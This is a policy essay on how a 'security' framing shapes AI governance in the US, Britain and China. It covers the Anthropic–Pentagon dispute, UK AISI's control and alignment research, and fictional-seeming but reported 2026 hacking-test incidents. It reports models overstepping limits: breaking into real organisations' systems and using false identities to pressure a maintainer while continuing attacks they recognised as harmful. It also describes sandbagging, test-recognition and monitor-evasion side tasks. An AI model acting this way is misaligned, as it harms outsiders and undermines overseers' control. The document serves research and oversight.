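American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version: alignment training, safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept by contract. The safeguards in the government version were weaker. They could not intervene, and they recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see.

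The dispute was over the third layer. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two prohibitions.

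Anthropic gave different reasons for its positions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That is a claim about a safety property, and in principle a test could settle it. On surveillance, Anthropic mostly argued that AI makes possible things that existing law doesn't address. That argument is about what the government should be allowed to do, which no test of the model could settle. The company also raised a technical worry that Claude might gather more information about Americans "than the user intended", which describes misalignment.

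On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. These measures were separate from the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's newer models that June.

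One Pentagon argument doesn't depend on dislike of Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. An officer under fire can't wait for such a call. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

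However, the uncertainty was more legal than technical. The limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, enforce the policy, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From an opaque model to an untrusted company

In the four-page memorandum behind the designation, Michael warned that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors". He also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle, and that Claude's performance might "drift". Several of these worries concern alignment and provenance, and they are reasonable for any buyer of a model whose workings nobody fully understands.

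In court, the government conceded that Anthropic's Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and it backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a hidden way in. At a hearing on May 19, its lawyer said the main issue was trust and pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). One of the judges, Gregory Katsas, thought a concern remained even without a kill switch, saying, "The model is unpredictable."

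If unpredictability were the real problem, the remedy would be to test every model the military buys more strictly. The Pentagon blacklisted one company and, in May 2026, announced agreements to put the systems of eight AI companies on its classified networks, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* records. It may well have tested those systems carefully, but the supply-chain law directed the argument toward the supplier's loyalty, and a model from a fully cooperative company could have the same hidden faults. Here the security framing shifted attention from alignment to assured access rather than to robustness against attackers.

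### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27, 2026. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or secretly add unwanted functions. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition and that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract. She also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

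The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, it had declined to suspend the designation during a military conflict. On September 25, it ruled 2-1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the majority's view, balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

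On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

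Neither court decided whom a military model should obey. The California case was about retaliation and procedure, and the Washington case was about how far judges should defer to the Pentagon. Nguyen lists who could set the limits: the AI company, the executive branch with its own reading of "lawful", the courts, or Congress. He favors Congress. That would help alignment work, because a developer could train a model to follow published legal limits but would have to guess at an official's unpublished reading of the law.

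### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is more concrete about intended goals than NSPM-11. It dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must undergo realistic testing, including against enemies who adapt.

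The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within limits of time and place that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask for instructions. This is an alignment requirement for a narrow task, though it was written years before chatbots and without the vocabulary of AI safety. Because the intention is specific, engineers can test whether the weapon meets it, for example by checking whether a drone left its assigned area, whereas compliance with an instruction such as "Settle the billing dispute without doing anything I would object to" is much harder to check.

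NSPM-11 required an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and annual reviews after that. No published update had been reported by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions without replacing them, while experts disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Horowitz thinks a revision makes sense because the technology is moving quickly, but cautions that everything depends on its substance.

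Meanwhile, the military has continued to organize for such weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that officials had near-term deadlines for setting it up. If the command is set up before the new directive is ready, its early purchases will follow the 2023 rules, which were not written for general-purpose language models.

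### Has the race lowered the military's safety thresholds?

Armed forces had ways of deciding whether a machine was safe enough long before they bought language models. Under the 2012 version of the American standard MIL-STD-882, engineers list hazards and rate the severity and likelihood of each. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". If the probability of it occurring during an item's lifetime is at least one in a thousand, the risk is high, and only a senior acquisition official may accept it. If the probability is below one in a million, the risk is medium, and the program manager may accept it.

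Software is harder to rate because nobody can easily estimate how often it will fail, so its rating under the standard depends on how much control it has. The most demanding requirements apply to software that can cause a death on its own, with no time for a person to intervene. Engineers must analyze its requirements, design and code, and test it in depth. A language model fits this scheme badly because its behavior comes from its weights, which nobody can review the way an engineer reviews code. Officials can keep such a model away from lethal functions, find a substitute for the code review, or relax the standard.

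In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accused AI companies and AI safety organizations of using talk of an arms race with China to justify "safety revisionism". The phrase refers to borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and giving them looser meanings.

The best part of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is their historical comparison. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level that people already accept in daily life. Engineers set numerical limits despite having a dangerous rival, so rivalry alone can't justify abandoning them now. Starr also thought that in a democracy,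 experts should measure a risk and let others decide whether it is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the popular shortcut of accepting any AI system that does no worse than an average person, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

Some later events support them. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under NSPM-11, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available "without delay". The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

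The Anthropic dispute fits their account less well, because the company itself said its product was not reliable enough for lethal use, and the military objected to the restriction. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that neither a company nor the Pentagon should set the limit alone, a view close to Nguyen's position that Congress should decide.

Both assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations suggest that safety remains a priority despite the AI race. Nguyen describes NSPM-11 as an "assured intelligence model" that treats speed and safeguards "as joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Horowitz finds that, rhetoric aside, it shows "more continuity than change" from Biden's memorandum. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, told Breaking Defense that he saw no "dramatic break" and that the text emphasizes "the right things about testing, steerability,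 and controllability".

Misbehaving models may also have pushed the administration toward caution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* lists "rogue behavior by advanced AI models" among the reasons the administration reconsidered its hands-off approach. These models had got around limits set by their programmers. On that account, officials responded to misalignment because they had come to see it as a security problem.

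These assessments address only part of the AI Now argument, because continuity with Biden's policy doesn't show that either policy met the older engineering standards. NSPM-11 requires reliability without giving a failure rate, and controllability without stating how quickly a person must be able to intervene. MIL-STD-882 still applies to weapons, but a model that summarizes intelligence or suggests targets may reach soldiers as ordinary software, outside the process that assigns hazard ratings. The test methods due in October could fill that gap if they set numerical limits for particular uses. Horowitz questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out what it has written.

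## Do Britain and China leave alignment out when they speak of security?

If a security framing by itself pushes alignment aside, it should do so outside the United States too. Britain is a good test because it switched from "safety" to "security" on a single day and kept the same institute, so the institute's work before and after is easy to compare. China is a different kind of test because its government counts political stability as part of national security.

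### What Britain dropped and what it kept

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), on February 14, 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of risks the institute would study. Each of these involves a malicious person. The institute would also have a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

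Some observers expected a much larger retreat. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* concluded that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" in general and turn to cybersecurity and crime. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute took the safety institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to AI for defense and national security.

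Kyle, however, used a security argument to keep loss of control on the institute's agenda. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he called the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic" and something to avoid "at all costs". Ten days later, he wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Kyle, 2025).

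In the letter, Kyle also said his department would address bias through a funding competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through its work on AI assurance, which helps organizations check the systems they adopt. Neither program, as he described them, tests the most capable models before release. So the government would still work on bias, but not through the team that had early access to those models.

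Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim can't be entirely right, since the founding paper of 2023 listed biased output among the subjects for testing. Ministers also have an interest in making a change look small, so the subjects the institute went on to study are better evidence than these statements.

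### The research agenda of May 2025

Less than three months after the renaming, the institute published its plans. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six risk areas:

- cyber misuse
- "dual-use" science, which can serve good or harmful ends
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- AI's influence on people

The first three concern people who use AI to do harm. The work on autonomous systems covers loss of control. The last two include overreliance on AI, unreliable output, job losses and emotional attachment to chatbots, all of which can occur without an adversary. Societal resilience was new in 2025, so the institute took on some public-safety subjects under its new name. Bias is not among the planned topics.

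The institute studies loss of control by breaking a worrying ability into parts and testing each part. For self-replication, it built 50 tasks. In one, a model must copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model that judges its conduct noticing. The institute's agenda also includes plans to test models' tendencies, such as whether they try to preserve themselves or get around controls. American orders have mostly covered only abilities.

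Models may also hide what they can do or would do. The agenda describes three ways:

- A model misbehaves so rarely that a limited number of tests is likely to miss it.
- It waits until it sees evidence that the date is later than any test before release would be.
- It recognizes a test and deliberately does badly.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of catching it. If people used that model millions of times a day, it would still misbehave dozens of times a day.

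Two teams work on remedies. The control team assumes that a model may be misaligned and looks for protections that work even if it is, such as having another model monitor it. In the team's test environments, an agent gets a legitimate main task and a harmful side task that it must complete without being caught. For the office agent in the earlier examples, the main task might be to settle the billing dispute and the side task to send out the customer file. The team's four side tasks are stealing model weights, stealing secrets such as passwords, running unauthorized copies of a model inside an AI company, and sabotaging safety research.

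The alignment team tries to keep models from attempting harm. It began with honesty, because a dishonest system could conceal its other faults. One method it studies is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can tell which is right. This work is theoretical computer science and has little to do with espionage or hacking. The team wants to prove that a system will be honest if its training is completed. One known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute.

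The agenda still gives plenty of attention to attackers, with work on jailbreaks and poisoned training data and a public contest in agent hijacking. The institute had teams and plans for both robustness and alignment, so one did not replace the other there.

In his 2026 essay *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until that year, explains why the subjects need different methods. Companies agree on how people might misuse AI to make biological weapons and have defenses in place, so testers can try to break those defenses. When the institute began its work on control, no developer had defenses in place, so the institute's researchers had to invent some before they could attack them. Alignment, he writes, is "subtler still". His account supports the view that alignment is harder to test, but the institute started work on it anyway.

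### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest investment in outside alignment research came after the renaming. In July 2025 the UK government announced the Alignment Project, with partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). It started with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

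The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which reviewers shortlisted 101. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if all the money went to the 60 projects. Recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, and Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training easier to predict. The nonprofit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

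Officials described this work in security terms. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Ministers also argued on economic grounds that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the launch came a week after the White House had called for similar funding. Both governments endorsed alignment research in the same month without giving up their talk of security or growth.

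The British government provided only part of the £27 million, however. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and several charities also contributed. The institute tests models from some of these companies, so its dependence on their money is a possible conflict of interest, although outside experts reviewed the proposals.

Officials promised a second round of applications to the project for the summer of 2026, but by August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page described applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely". It mentioned plans for other academic grants but gave no reason for the change.

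A likely cause is that the people who ran the project had left. In June 2026, Irving and researchers from the alignment team announced a nonprofit, now called Resolution, that would work on the theory of alignment and use AI to speed up the research. Resolution soon had far more money than the Alignment Project, the £27 million (roughly $36 million) project it grew out of. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

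Nothing in Irving's account suggests that the security framing drove the departures or that ministers had turned against alignment. He gave family reasons for returning to California and wrote that the friction of working in government had fallen during his time there. He still advises his former employer, so he has reason to be polite. The departures did show how much of the program depended on a few people.

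### Did Britain's work on loss of control grow?

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from before the institute was renamed and 72 from then until late October 2026. Judging roughly by title and summary, only one of the earlier posts is mainly about loss of control or misalignment, compared with about 17 of the later ones.

| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
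|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 (June 2026) |
| Research on loss of control | A team on safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe | Separate work on autonomy, control and alignment |
| Grants to outside researchers | Up to £200,000 each, for the safety of AI in wider society | Up to £1 million each, for alignment |
| Posts mainly on loss of control or misalignment | About 1 of 25 | About 17 of 72 |
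| Bias | Among the subjects planned in 2023 | Excluded |

The later posts include direct tests of misalignment. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute reported on three versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of them unreleased. In April 2026, it described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. This work continued after the alignment researchers left. The institute published a study in September of unauthorized attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations, and another in November on how tests can make a monitoring system look more reliable than it is. An incident during the institute's testing that summer gave it another reason to examine how models behave.

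These figures don't show that the new name caused the growth. The institute was barely a year old when Kyle renamed it, and it was already hiring. Models also became capable enough to act on their own, which gave testers more misbehavior to study. The control and alignment teams grew out of the safety-case team that Irving had helped start in 2024. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, the institute was hiring for both teams specifically to counter loss of control. The record does rule out a general retreat from the subject.

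The cut to bias work is harder to measure. No title or summary in either period mentions bias or discrimination, so the renaming seems to have ended a planned line of work more than a large existing one. This is still a loss, because the institute sees powerful models before the public does, and nobody there is now responsible for checking whether those models treat some groups worse than others.

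The AI Security Institute's *About* page gave its budget in June 2026 as £66 million a year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. The same package includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity programs. The announcement presents all this spending as defense against threats and doesn't mention alignment when describing the institute's share, so the extra money could go mostly to work on hacking and weapons.

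Ministers still talk about control, though. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a deal among the G20 countries in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

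### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* appears in the terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" would normally have the same name in Chinese, so Kyle's announcement would be hard to translate. Translators choose "safety" or "security" when they put Chinese documents into English, so the English word may reflect the translator's choice rather than the original's emphasis.

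China's official concept of national security is unusually broad. Xi Jinping introduced a "comprehensive" version of it in 2014, founded on political security, which in practice means above all the continued rule of the Communist Party. The 2015 National Security Law defines national security as the relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty and territory, the people's welfare, economic development and other major interests.

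Under such a definition, a chatbot is a security problem if it criticizes the party, helps build a weapon or escapes its operators. The framing doesn't exclude alignment, but it gives officials little guidance on which problem to address first, so their priorities are clearer from the rules they enforce.

### What China recommends and what it requires

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's broadest official account of AI risk. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

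Version 1.0 already warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 included preventing loss of control in one of its basic principles. It divides risks into flaws in the technology, such as unexplainable models and poisoned data; dangers from its use, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons; and wider effects on society, such as unemployment and emotional dependence on chatbots. It also recommends that people be able to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. On this evidence, Chinese security officials give at least as much weight to loss of control as the American orders of 2025 and 2026 did.

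The framework also treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a risk. Version 1.0 warned that some countries use export restrictions and other barriers to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. American officials worry that a Chinese model may carry hidden influence, while Chinese officials worry that an American supplier may cut them off. Both concerns are about who controls the technology and have little to do with whether a model pursues its user's goals.

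But the framework is voluntary guidance, and the binding rules are mostly about content. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites people to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the national regulator. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, which gives the state a right of access that neither Britain's institute nor CAISI has.

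TC260 turned these duties into tests. Its basic security requirements for generative AI, published in February 2024 and developed into a national standard the following year, list 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of core socialist values
- discrimination
- commercial misconduct, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- failure to meet the needs of services that must be especially accurate or reliable

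The 2024 version told companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions and to test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. In a separate test, the model had to refuse at least 95% of questions that it should not answer. In a third, it could refuse no more than 5% of questions that it should answer. Without this last limit, a company could pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics, history or religion at all.

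Such standards are formally voluntary, but regulators rely on them when deciding whether to register a service. This gives them more force than any American standard for AI behavior, which makes the choice of subjects more telling. The tests have passing scores for political content but none for deception, sabotage or resistance to correction.

Political content rules are in one sense a form of alignment, because the state decides what a model should value and tests whether the model complies. CAISI's scores for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points measure nearly the same thing from the US side. Neither kind of test shows much about how a model behaves at work. The office agent could pass every Chinese test and still send the customer file to a contractor. The 2023 measures cover only services offered to the public, so they would not apply if the company had built the agent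 only for its own staff.

Later Chinese rules have broadened the scope somewhat. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to better monitoring of AI risks, but they don't give companies a specific test for loss of control. A draft regulation from December 2025 would require providers of humanlike chatbots to respond to signs of emotional dependence. It concerns users' welfare, much like the British institute's research on emotional bonds with AI.

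### How the three countries compare

| | Britain | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force of government testing | Voluntary cooperation by companies | Assessment and registration required for many public services | Voluntary in form, with pressure from export controls |
| Main source of expertise | More than 100 technical staff at UK AISI | Regulators, standards committees, universities and state-backed laboratories | A small civilian center, the NSA and national laboratories |
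| Loss of control | In-house research, grants and published tests | Principle in voluntary guidance | Research plans, and requirements for military and intelligence AI |
| Political content | Outside the institute's remit | Tests with passing scores | Tests of Chinese models, and neutrality rules for federal purchases |
| Foreign dependence | Money for British chips and AI companies | Warnings about cut-off supplies | Warnings about Chinese models, and promotion of American exports |

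Britain has the weakest legal powers in this comparison and the most published work on misalignment. Kyle told companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". This probably helps the institute get early access, since a company risks less by showing its model to researchers than to a regulator. But a company can also refuse testing or ignore the findings. China can make companies comply, but so far its requirements mainly cover the content models produce for the public.

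Researchers also make a difference. Britain hired people who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them time and money to choose their own problems. China has able alignment researchers too, and in February 2025 several leading universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. But the association is a network of existing organizations, not a large government laboratory with its own testers. The American center has some of the same expertise as Britain's, but a much smaller budget.

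### What two cases can prove

Britain explicitly adopted a security framing and did more work on alignment afterward, which disproves the strongest version of the claim. This doesn't show that the framing has no effect, because nobody knows what the institute would have done under its old name. It might have grown just as fast and kept bias on its list.

Britain is also an unusually favorable case. The institute's founders were worried about loss of control before anyone called it a security issue, and they already employed people who could study it. Kyle then said the models themselves could be a source of danger. A government without such a team, or with a minister who spoke only of hostile states, might have come closer to the American result.

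China is weaker evidence about cause. Its officials never switched from a safety framing to a security one, so there is no earlier period to compare. The state also controlled what newspapers and websites could publish long before chatbots existed. Its focus on content could come from its idea of security, from one-party rule or from regulators extending a system they already had, any of which would produce nearly the same rules.

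Discrimination is among the 31 risks in the Chinese tests, so a document written for security also covers a fairness property. Britain and the United States both narrowed their work on bias as they turned to security, but the Chinese list shows that officials can address both when they define security broadly enough.

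## Does robustness against attackers also protect against misalignment?

Defending AI against attackers protects only partly against misalignment. Secure networks and good monitoring limit the damage from a misbehaving model as well as from a hacker. But tests and training aimed at hostile inputs don't cover cases in which a model misbehaves without one, so a government that tests only against attackers would leave those cases untested. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that several leading models had broken into other organizations' systems without any hostile input.

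### Two failure rates

The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the strongest attack tried makes the system do the attacker's task. A misalignment rate is the share of ordinary tasks in which the system does harm with no attacker present. The first counts only sessions under attack, so it has to be multiplied by the frequency of attacks before anyone can compare it with the second:

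share of harmful sessions = a × h + (1 − a) × m

Here *a* is the share of sessions that attackers target, *h* is the attack success rate and *m* is the misalignment rate.

In an invented example, companies run the office agent in a million sessions, and attackers target one session in 1,000. At first, 40% of the attacks succeed, and the agent does harm unprompted in 1% of the other sessions. The developer then trains the agent to resist hijacking, and the attack success rate falls to 4%.

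| Invented example, per million sessions | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hijackings | 400 (0.04%) | 40 (0.004%) |
| Harm with no attacker | 9,990 (about 1%) | 9,990 (about 1%) |
| All harmful sessions | 10,390 | 10,030 |

The training made the agent ten times harder to hijack but reduced the total number of harmful sessions by only about 3.5%. But if attackers targeted more than about one session in 41, hijacking would have been the larger problem before the training. Severity also matters, because an attacker goes after the most valuable files, while many unprompted failures may be trivial.

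The example assumes that training against hijacking leaves the misalignment rate unchanged. In practice, that depends on how much the two failures have in common.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

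Nobody had hijacked these agents. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is not a misalignment rate for ordinary work, because the challenge was hard and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

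By then, two companies had disclosed breaches by their own models during hacking tests. On July 21, OpenAI said that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. The Claude models had not escaped their test environment. Someone had misconfigured it and left it connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that they had no access.

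Anthropic at first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which was plausible because the models had been led to expect a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its mind and identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the run.

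In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, British researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much ignorance contributed to the model's attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the attack. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples.

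Teaching such a model to recognize harm would apparently not be enough, because it could already recognize it when asked. The finding is limited to hacking challenges and relies partly on a model's answers about itself. Most of the other models in the experiment showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, but the size of the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

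Days after the two companies' disclosures, the White House finished the hacking tests that President Trump had ordered in June (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The breaches didn't prompt the tests, but they did show officials that capable models might attack outsiders without anyone asking them to, which a measure of hacking ability doesn't capture.

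### Ability and inclination

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to consider a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers scoring rubrics and test questions for measuring propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models them mathematically by extending item response theory, which CAISI used to estimate China's lag. In the standard theory, more ability always means a better chance of success. But a system can fail by having too much or too little risk aversion, so the extended model gives each task a lower and an upper limit for the propensity.

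The agent in the billing dispute had to be persistent enough to pursue the contractor, but not so persistent that it would send out the whole customer file. A test of how well it reads invoices or writes emails wouldn't show where its persistence falls between those limits. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* tested four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to give opinions on unfamiliar subjects, and found predictable differences in performance between systems of similar ability. None of the four was a willingness to break rules, so the method is still unproven for misalignment.

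Järviniemi and colleagues measured something closer to that willingness. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why models refrained.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
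|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be impractical, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. A hacking benchmark could help predict which models would succeed in an attack, but it could not predict that Mythos 5 would attempt one 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1.

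Even these results are hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and they may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently when the targets are real. The AI Security Institute calls finding out whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what they can do.

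Ability tests are still useful for deciding which models to examine first, because a model that can't hack can't do this kind of harm. They also produce evidence of what a model is inclined to do, if somebody looks for it. The misconduct in July happened during an ability test, but a score showing only whether the model solved the challenge would not have revealed it. American officials who get 30 days with a new model could search the logs of their hacking tests for actions against anyone other than the permitted target. Searching the logs would take little work compared with running the tests.

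### Which methods serve both aims

Red-team tests for hijacking and those for misalignment both need a simulated workplace, many repetitions and a search for the worst case. Järviniemi and colleagues used a version of Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system simulates the outside world so that the tested model's actions have no real effects. A team that has built such a simulation for one purpose can reuse it for the other.

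Scenarios designed to test robustness against attackers don't test for misalignment. Testers who keep improving their malicious instructions, as CAISI did in its hijacking experiments, don't learn what the agent does without those instructions.

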